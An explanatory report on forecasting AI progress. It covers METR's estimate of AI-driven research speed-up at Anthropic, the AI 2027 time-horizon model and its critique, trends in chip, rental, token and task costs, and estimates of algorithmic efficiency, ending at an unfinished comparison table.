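METR investigated this inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to unpublished data on training, compute and new models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but this estimate was very uncertain.

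In Whitfill and colleagues' model, ability can grow twice as fast only if compute also grows twice as fast. If METR is right, the model lacks an input that has become important. That alone would not establish a self-sustaining loop, which would require each improvement in AI to produce enough additional research to bring the next improvement sooner, even with a fixed supply of chips.

Davidson (2026) makes this distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the finding rules out the strongest claims that compute holds back research, since extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace. But he considers it quite possible that compute will become the main limit later, particularly if many new algorithms work only in larger training runs. He moved strongly towards expecting fully automated AI research early, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating after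 that.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that AI let them work up to 12 times faster.

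Forecasters who extrapolate only public results will see an acceleration late if it appears first in unreleased models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a plot of released models alone could show steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the plot includes Anthropic's internal models.

### How the AI Futures Project combines the methods

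The forecast behind *AI 2027* began with METR's curve and adjusted it for AI's contribution to research. The starting values were an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In some simulations the doubling time stayed constant, and in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

In this part of the forecast, the program averaged two speeds of progress, one for algorithms and one for compute. The algorithmic speed rose as AI became more useful to researchers. The compute speed stayed fixed, so neither a chip shortage nor a cut in spending could slow the forecast. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, which would make overall progress a little under five times as fast.

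The project's later AI Futures Model ties the time horizon to effective compute. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the rule. The first doubling of the horizon requires τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, the second requires d × τ, the third d² × τ, and so on. If d is 1, every doubling is equally hard and the horizon grows exponentially with steady growth in inputs. If d is below 1, the doublings get easier, and the total for an unlimited number of them is finite:

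total effective compute = τ / (1 − d)

Lifland's median for d is 0.92, which makes the total 12.5 times τ. An AI with that much effective compute would have an infinite time horizon, meaning it could reliably do any task a person could, however long.

As a rough illustration, suppose effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year and the horizon now doubles every six months, which was the upper end of the project's estimate in December 2025. Then τ is 0.6, the total needed is 7.5 orders of magnitude, and the wait is a little over six years. The wait would be twice as long if effective compute grew half as fast, and shorter if AI sped up research. The calculation works like Cotra's, except that the amount of compute needed comes from measured results instead of a comparison with the brain.

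The project also judges whether a simulation is on course by looking at coding speed-up (how much faster programmers work with AI) and AI companies' revenue. Each can correct for a weakness in the time horizon. Coding speed-up concerns real work, although employees' own estimates of it are unreliable. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for, but it also depends on prices and how quickly businesses adopt new products.

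In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, the project updated its forecasts again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the move towards earlier dates but disagreed with the project about 2027, putting the chance of fully automated AI research that year somewhat below 50%.

### titotal's objection

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the *AI 2027* forecast, mainly for its curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit within 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, a 15-minute horizon would double ten times in the same period and reach 256 hours.

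titotal argued that neither theory nor data justified choosing this curve. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and many curves fitted them. Two that titotal tried, each with three adjustable numbers, were almost indistinguishable on past data. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The forecast also performed poorly when run backwards, because it implied that AI had already sped up research far more since 2022 than its own makers believed.

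Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several errors. A programming mistake caused most of the problems with running the forecast backwards, and correcting it moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Lifland's median in the time-horizon version moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections, which included some from another critic and some of their own. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. They regarded corrections of this size as normal in a young field and still thought a flawed model was better than intuition alone.

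They also agreed that many curves fit the data. On the starting horizon, they replied that the ease of a doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is. A forecaster who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should therefore also assume a longer initial doubling time, which moves the whole curve later.

However, they defended growth that is faster than exponential, and said they should have given it more than the original 45% weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the curve must at some point rise faster than any exponential. They also argued that very long tasks mostly require planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. An AI that can do a thousand-year task may need to learn little more to do a two-thousand-year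 one.

The first argument implies that the curve will bend if such an AI is possible, but not when it will bend. Lifland guesses, based on his experience of programming, that the bend becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. METR's original tasks cannot measure that range reliably. For shorter tasks, Fithian's analysis doesn't support an early bend, because each doubling of task length beyond 30 minutes makes a task harder for AI by about the same amount.

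## What is getting cheaper: chips, rented hours, tokens or finished tasks

A time horizon shows whether a model can finish a task, but not what the attempt costs. Forecasters who work from inputs use the price of computation to estimate when a company could train a model. Customers instead rent chips by the hour, buy tokens or pay for finished tasks. In 2026 rented chips became more expensive while tokens became cheaper. Estimates for the price of a finished task range from a thirteenfold fall each year to no detectable change.

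A simple formula connects the prices, leaving out the seller's profit:

cost of a finished task = (price of a chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour) × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

If a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces a million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost $2. A task that takes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time then costs 40 cents on average, provided the customer can recognise a failure at no cost and try again. The rental price, tokens per hour, tokens per task and success rate can each change without the others, so a forecaster who knows only what chips cost can badly misjudge the cost of a finished task.

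### Chips

Epoch AI's estimate that price-performance grew 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%) is an average over what companies bought. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them in 2025 dollars, then fitted an exponential trend to the 12 results. The average jumps when buyers move to a new generation, so the gain over the previous year was 23% for chips bought in 2024 and 91% for those bought in 2025. A chip already on the market gets cheaper much more slowly. The price of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, fell from $30,000 to $26,000 in two years, while the newer GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar.

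An earlier study by Epoch AI found slower growth. The price-performance of graphics chips in general had doubled every 2.46 years, or grown by about 32% a year, while that of chips used in machine learning had doubled every 2.07 years, or about 40% a year. Over a decade, growth of 32% a year gives 16 times as much computation per dollar, compared with 54 times at the newer estimate of 49%. The newer series covers only three years and ends just after a change of chip generation, so the slower rates are a reasonable choice for a forecast covering several decades.

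Performance per dollar also depends on what counts as the price. For its series on leading data-centre chips, Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-chip server by eight, so the figure includes the networking between the chips. Its newer series uses the price of the chip or module alone. Few large buyers pay list price, so Epoch AI estimates one typical price for each chip from reported deals and executives' statements. Google's and Amazon's chips are harder to compare because the companies design them for their own use. Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, and on that basis Google's TPU v6e has nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit margin, so a company that designs its own chips instead of buying Nvidia's can get a large one-time drop in the cost of computation without any improvement in the technology.

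Numerical precision can change the measured price of computation by a factor of two or more. Chips work faster with shorter, less exact numbers, and developers have learned to train models with them. Suppose a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 2,000 trillion on 8-bit ones. Someone who counts operations records a doubling when developers switch to 8 bits. Epoch AI's newer series multiplies operations by the length of the numbers, so it shows no change. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, so it leaves out the faster calculations that AI training now relies on. A forecaster can reasonably use any of these measures, but has to use the same one for the price of computation and for the amount a model requires.

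All these figures are also based on chips running at their theoretical peak. In 2022, Cotra allowed for developers using more of that peak, which gave them 50% more computation per dollar, about as much as a year of Epoch AI's trend. Such gains cannot continue for long, because developers cannot use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

Chips are also only part of the cost of computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and that servers make up 60% of its total cost over time. The rest, which includes buildings, cooling and electricity, falls only if each operation also uses less power.

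### Rented hours

The price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals, some of which it arranges itself. It tracks contract prices rather than advertised hourly prices because most customers rent for six months or longer and providers seldom change the advertised price. When demand rises, providers tend to run out of chips before they raise prices. In early 2026, every type of chip was sold out at the advertised price, so that price understated the shortage.

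H100 rents rose, although most people in the industry had expected them to fall as Nvidia shipped its newer, more efficient Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis gives several reasons for the rise. AI agents that work through long tasks use far more tokens than a chatbot, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code became popular quickly. Demand also grew for image and video generation and for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

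Memory chips became scarce at the same time, and contract prices for some types were heading for four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres because they no longer expected to make enough money. The shortage therefore reduced the supply of computing time as well as making it more expensive to provide. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

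In March, SemiAnalysis expected rental prices to keep rising. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Demand was still growing later in the year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This increase doesn't show whether rental prices had risen further, because Anthropic could have spent more by renting more hours, paying more per hour, or both.

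Rents can rise even as computation gets cheaper to produce, because supply takes time to respond. The world's stock of chips is almost fixed from one month to the next. If customers want more hours than those chips can provide, the price rises until some customers give up, whatever the chips cost to make. An H100 that cost $26,000 and runs continuously for five years costs its owner about 59 cents an hour, before the server, building, electricity and interest. When rents are well above the full cost, owners make large profits and order more chips, and the new supply eventually pushes rents down. This can take years if memory makers and chip factories are also short of capacity. A shortage of components can also raise the cost of new chips for a while, so part of a high rent may cover that cost.

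For a training run in 2040, a forecaster needs the long-run cost, since chip makers will have had time to build more factories. The rise in rents up to March is small on that scale, because it cancelled only about ten months of progress at 49% a year and applied to an old chip that a buyer in 2040 would not use. For the next year or two, the forecaster needs to know what companies can get and at what price. The one-year index shows what a smaller company pays when it needs more computing time now, but it is a poor guide to what the largest developers pay, since they mostly own their chips or rent them for four or five years at prices fixed in advance.

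A shortage would matter more if demand for chips outgrew supply every year, because rental prices would stay above cost and the largest training run would be smaller than chip prices imply. Forecasters such as Cotra, who multiply a budget by FLOP per dollar, assume that enough chips are for sale.

### Tokens

Tokens became cheaper in the same year that chip rents rose. Fortune (2026) reports that American firms paid $1.15 per million tokens at the peak in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Firms paid less partly because they chose cheaper products. The most advanced models' share of use dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

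Tokens can get cheaper even when chips cost more to rent, as the formula above shows. If rent rises by 38% but each chip produces five times as many tokens an hour, the cost of a token falls by 72%. Developers get more tokens from each chip by using smaller models, including ones trained on a larger model's outputs, and better software for running them. In one technique, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them together, which is faster than having the large model write them one at a time.

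Researchers separate price cuts from changes in what people buy by fixing a level of ability and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Epoch AI did this with six tests and found that the price per token had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. For GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest falls were also the most recent, and Epoch AI doubted that they would last.

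The newsletter Latent Space points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score that the company's flagship, GPT-5.4, had reached about four months earlier, at about a thirteenth of the price per token. But OpenAI had just cut its prices, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks that summer. A company can cut its price by accepting less profit, so a price war makes computation look more efficient than it is.

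Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower decline. Zhu built a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers, where the product keeps improving. The first step was to estimate each model's ability from 4,605 test scores. Zhu then matched these estimates with prices from archived web pages and fitted the following equation to overlapping 13-month periods:

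log(price) = α + β × ability + δ(month)

β is the extra price that sellers charge for more ability, and δ is the general level of prices in a given month. The change in δ shows how the price of a fixed level of ability has moved. From January 2025 to July 2026, it fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An index that followed each model's own price recorded a fall of only 7% a year, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price. The average list price even rose slightly, so the whole 40% came from better models.

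Half of the index's total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. A forecaster who extends the average rate assumes that such releases will continue at the same pace.

The estimated rate of decline also depends on which tests are used to measure ability. Zhu found signs that six of the ten tests used to anchor the ability scale might be unreliable, perhaps because developers had trained models on the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models but did change the distances between them, which affect a price index. Across all the combinations Zhu tried, the central estimate of the decline ranged from 29% to 59% a year.

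Even a fall of 59% a year is only 2.4-fold, compared with Epoch AI's ninefold to 900-fold. The two studies cover different years, and Epoch AI follows the cheapest model at each level of ability, whereas Zhu averages over all models on sale. That second difference cannot explain the whole gap, because the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Which models people buy also seems to matter. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, prices fell about sevenfold a year when Zhu weighted every model equally and about 21-fold when Zhu weighted them by use. The sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, but it suggests that posted prices can leave out much of what customers save by switching models.

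### Finished tasks

Cheaper tokens do not guarantee cheaper work, because newer models often use more tokens per task. Suppose the price falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens while the tokens used per task rise from 50,000 to a million. The cost of an attempt doubles from 50 cents to $1, even though an index of token prices would show a 90% fall.

Whether the customer is worse off depends on what the extra tokens achieve. If the success rate on the same task rises from 40% to 90%, the cost per success falls from $1.25 to $1.11. If the model used to do ten minutes of a person's work and now does four hours, the cost of replacing an hour of human work falls from $3 to 25 cents. If the model only takes longer to reach the same answer, the customer pays twice as much for that answer.

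Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by pricing whole tests. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test, from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest available price, using archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. In their main results, which include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, this cost fell fivefold to tenfold a year on science and mathematics tests. When they included all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

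The average combines very different rates of decline. On the science test, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The evidence on programming is weak because Gundlach and colleagues had only 19 models for that test, and their result is compatible with no fall in cost.

They also tried to separate the causes. Anyone can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They took the fall in price for these models, divided out the fall in hardware prices, and were left with about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Because this is a remainder, it also includes anything they did not measure, such as changes in chip rental prices. SemiAnalysis puts the low point for H100 contract prices in October 2025, the month the study's price data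 end, so part of the threefold gain may have come from cheap computing time. The threefold figure also concerns the computation needed to run a model, so forecasters should not use it as a measure of training efficiency in the effective compute equation.

Meanwhile, the total cost of running a test stayed level or rose. The cost of reaching any given score fell, but developers spent the savings, and often more, on larger models and longer reasoning to reach higher scores. Testing some models on the programming tasks cost thousands of dollars. A customer who always wants the best model may therefore never pay less.

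Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found a faster fall in cost in September 2026. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they used five tests of mathematics, science and games, and counted the tokens each model needed as well as their price. At each date they took the cheapest model that could reach a given score. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 answered difficult science questions for 30 cents each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for 0.04 cents each. Chip price-performance improving at 49% a year would explain only about a sixth of a 13-fold annual fall, measured on a logarithmic scale.

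The cost of an AI ability falls fastest just after the ability appears. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, it falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later, which compound to about 75-fold and fivefold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer a new ability may charge extra until competitors arrive, but they did not test this. They also warn that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, and that few customers switch every time a cheaper model appears.

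Zhu also tried to measure the cost of a finished task but could not determine whether it was rising or falling. One version of the index fell by 0.48 a year in logarithms and the other two rose by 0.31 and 0.79, but all three intervals included zero. Zhu has withdrawn a result for tasks that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, so the index could not show changes in how many tokens a model used.

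This does not contradict the 13-fold estimate. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest at some level in Emberson and Roodman's study, and Zhu states that the data cannot test that study's result. But they show how little is known about the typical customer. The studies that found rapid price falls used tests with clear answers and tracked the price for a buyer who always picks the cheapest model that performs well enough.

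### Whether new abilities stay expensive

Toby Ord, who expects AI progress to slow in 2027 or later, argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the growing length of the tasks AI can do may hide a growing cost. He points out that since GPT-2, models have grown about 4,000-fold and now produce about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Better algorithms and chips have offset much of the added cost, but perhaps not all of it. If AI does tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, an hour's worth of work costs the same as before. If the cost grows faster than the task length, AI labour becomes more expensive per hour of work, and a model might be able to do a week's work long before anyone would pay for it.

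Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for longer outputs every time somebody uses the model. He also thinks reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer outputs. In OpenAI's chart for its first reasoning model, o1, 100 times more output raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

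Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that harder tasks often need more steps and that the cost of those steps recurs with every use. Its main objection is that Ord compared models that were the best available when they came out, which leaves out how cheaply later models can do the same work. On a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimated that costs generally fall fivefold to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

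Epoch AI also doubted the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of its chart, Ord had only a few points to work with, and developers have probably improved their reinforcement learning methods since then. One study at a much smaller scale found that a better method more than doubled the gain from additional training.

Both can be right about the costs they describe. The newest ability can cost more each year while every older one gets cheaper, and Gundlach and colleagues found that pattern in their data. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how long a new ability takes to become affordable. The table shows how long it takes for AI to cost no more than a person if it starts at 10 or 100 times a person's cost.

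| Yearly fall in cost | Starting at 10 times a person's cost | Starting at 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Zhu's rate for tokens) | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 13-fold (Emberson and Roodman) | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

If costs fall at the rates measured for whole tests, the delay is short compared with the differences between forecasters' dates. It matters only if costs fall about as slowly as Zhu's list prices, or if the first version is extremely expensive. Epoch AI gives two reasons the fall could slow. Very small models may never handle long and varied tasks, however well developers train them, and the small models that do well on tests seem less reliable elsewhere.

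There may be no delay between a model becoming able to do a task and doing it for less than a person would charge. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that when a model does tasks at the limit of its 50% time horizon, its computation costs about 3% of what a person would charge, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that people confuse two causes of rising bills. A model may use more computation on the same task, which cannot go on forever, or it may take on a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it. Redwood Research thinks that most of the recent progress does not come from using more computation on the same task.

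This estimate contradicts Ord's suspicion that an hour's worth of AI work is getting more expensive. If it is right, cost is not a separate obstacle for the kinds of tasks METR measures. But it covers only computation, and a model at its 50% horizon fails half the time. If a person has to check each attempt, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, each attempt costs 13% of the human price and each success costs 26%. That is still cheap, but most of the money pays for checking, which cheaper tokens will not reduce.

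Research often has no finished task to price, so METR has compared the cost of improvements in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the human effort behind each 1% gain in speed at roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, though METR considers the number very uncertain. An agent that spends more than that for the same gain is more expensive than a person, even if each of its attempts is cheap. Most of the human time went into ideas that did not work, and an agent's failed ideas also count towards its cost.

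A chip shortage could make the newest models expensive to use even while older abilities keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI expects such a shortage to raise frontier model prices, especially for agents that have to keep a lot of text in memory, and to push ordinary users towards smaller models. Those users may lose little, since small models soon gain the same abilities. Companies that want AI to speed up their own research may lose more, because they want the newest abilities immediately and in large quantities.

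For them, the amount of computation per task matters more than the price. Davidson's example of automated research relied on about 100 million AI copies working at once. Epoch AI estimates that all the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could simultaneously support 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models. If a new system needed 100 times as much computation per task as those agents, the same hardware could run only about 0.3 million to 1.7 million. A fivefold to tenfold yearly fall in price would make up the difference in two to three years if it came from greater efficiency, but not if it came from companies accepting smaller profits.

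## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Forecasters who use the effective compute equation need to know how fast the training compute for a given ability falls. The falling cost of running models is a poor guide to this rate. Published estimates range from a 1.7-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year. Over five years, the slowest rate cuts the requirement by a factor of about 13 and the fastest by a factor of nearly 800 million. The estimates vary this widely partly because researchers studied different years and different kinds of progress, and partly because every method they have used is fragile.

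### Retraining models to a fixed score

The most direct method is to pick an old result, train newer models until they match it, and count the FLOP each one uses. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, picked the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet. They trained open-source versions of later classifiers until each one reached that score, and calculated:

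training compute = FLOP per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

EfficientNet, from 2019, used 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same performance, because it needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many FLOP per pass. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold each year. Over the seven years between the two models, Moore's law at its original pace would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

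Small choices about training affect the measured gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the 44-fold gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer models adjusted their parameters early in training, which often made them look two to four times as efficient.

The rate of decline depends more on the task than on the level of accuracy. The compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier than AlexNet, halved every 17 months, close to the AlexNet result. In machine translation, a transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, so the requirement halved every six months. Hernandez and Brown found even faster gains in Go and Dota, but each of those came from a single research group over a year or less.

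Before Hernandez and Brown's study, the main survey was Katja Grace's from 2013, which was the only other source Cotra knew of. It covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. In these fields, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware had. Grace advised readers to treat the figures as optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure a field that is improving quickly. The same caution applies to Hernandez and Brown's results, because they chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where everyone agreed progress had been large.

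### Catch-up and frontier progress

Retraining can measure only catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better algorithms and data rather than more compute. To express frontier progress as a saving in compute, a researcher has to estimate how much compute older methods would need to match the newest model, because nobody runs the enormously expensive experiment of training with older methods until they match it.

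The two rates can differ, and researchers disagree about which is faster. Hernandez and Brown thought that efficiency often improves most before an ability first appears. They guessed that DQN, an earlier game-playing method, might have needed at least a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to reach the same level at Go. Catch-up measurements start with AlphaGo, so they leave out this gain. For the same reason, Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold figure might greatly understate progress in image classification.

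There are good reasons to expect faster catch-up with language models. One is that a developer can use distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an older language model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute, excluding the compute used to train BERT. Distillation can't give a developer an ability that no existing model has. Another reason is that followers know the result is possible and often have some idea of how the leader achieved it.

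A forecaster should therefore choose the rate that fits the question. Cotra wanted to know when somebody could first afford to train a transformative model, which depends on frontier progress. Catch-up progress determines how soon smaller developers can match the leaders. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, addresses this second question, because rules that apply only to large training runs stop working once small runs can produce dangerous models. It cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. A thousandfold fall would take more than six years at the slower rate and about 20 months at the faster one.

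### Fitting a model to published results

Researchers can avoid the cost of retraining by analysing results that others have already published. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the scaling law that Epoch AI also used in its Direct Approach, and added the passage of time:

L = A/(N × e^(g × t))^α + B/(D × e^(h × t))^β

As before, L is the model's error, N its number of parameters and D the number of tokens in its training text. The new terms are t, the years since a chosen starting date, and g and h, the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more useful. Ho and colleagues left out the term for unavoidable error because their data were too poor to estimate it and including it made little difference.

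Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two rates add:

halving time of the compute requirement = ln 2/(g + h)

For example, if better methods double the value of a token every 12 months and the value of a parameter every 24 months, the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to the scores of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They tried around 90 versions and checked how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to threefold, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. This interval roughly matches the two- to sixfold range that Bengio and colleagues cite.

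The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes the preferred equation is right. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best versions of the equation, the median hardly changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data gives an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

It's hard to tell whether better methods or larger training runs produced the improvement, because developers adopted both in the same years. The headline rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but the data contain no direct example of a gain even half that size. Ho and colleagues pointed out that they would be unlikely to see one, since nobody trained the early models with huge amounts of compute.

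The equation also treats all models published at the same time as equally well designed, although some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Parker Whitfill (2025) shows that this can bias the estimate if a laboratory's choice of compute depends on the quality of its methods.

If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, then in any given year large models will be better partly because of methods that the data don't record. An analyst who fits the equation will attribute this advantage to compute, and so attribute too little of the progress over time to algorithms. If the best laboratories instead use their skill to save compute, the analyst will attribute too much of the progress to algorithms.

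This bias could be very large. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts in Epoch AI's newsletter that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his estimate. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13%. This is an extreme case, and the bias could also go the other way. More data of the same kind would not remove it. Researchers would need to know how good each laboratory's methods were, or run controlled experiments.

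### Drawing lines through the most efficient models

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, measured catch-up progress with a simpler method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. Scher chose a score on the index, then picked out the first model in the data to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He fitted a straight line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and used its slope to calculate how fast the compute needed for that score falls each year.

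For a score of 20, the line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and passes through eight models by July 2025, and the compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year. For a score of 35, it fell 26-fold a year, based on five models released between January and September 2025. Scher repeated this for scores at five-point intervals. The median rate was 16-fold a year, which halves the compute needed every 2.9 months. An average weighted toward the scores he trusted more was 57-fold a year, which he rounded to 60.

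He also checked the result against two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher on the index and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. An 11-fold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 47-fold a year. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but it shows that reductions of this size occur.

Taking earlier research into account, Scher estimated catch-up progress at about 20-fold a year rather than 60-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. He had previously believed the usual figure of threefold.

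### Combining many tests

The fourth method uses the ability scores that Ho and colleagues (2025) calculated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by placing models from different years on one scale. They related each score to training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

C is the model's ability and F is its training compute. The constant k measures how much ability rises with compute when the algorithms and data stay the same, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data.

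They first estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. The four models in each family differ in size, but Meta trained them in nearly the same way. The estimates averaged 0.168. Using this average, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. A developer still using the old methods would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much training compute to match one year's improvement.

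This estimate suits a forecast of the frontier better than Scher's because it follows the best models of each period and uses k to work out what older methods could have done with more compute. But it depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall, a difference Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range was from no improvement to a 50-fold fall a year.

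They also tried following the models with the best algorithms and data for their time, instead of the most capable ones, which raised the estimate to ninefold. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and time together gave 20-fold. Lines like Scher's gave a median of tenfold, but the estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

Estimating k from every model with known compute lowered the rate for the most capable models to 2.7-fold. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a single line fitted to all of them overstates how much compute helps.

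### The estimates side by side

The table also includes an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which Epoch AI reports, and Anson Ho's own best guess.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Yearly fall | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
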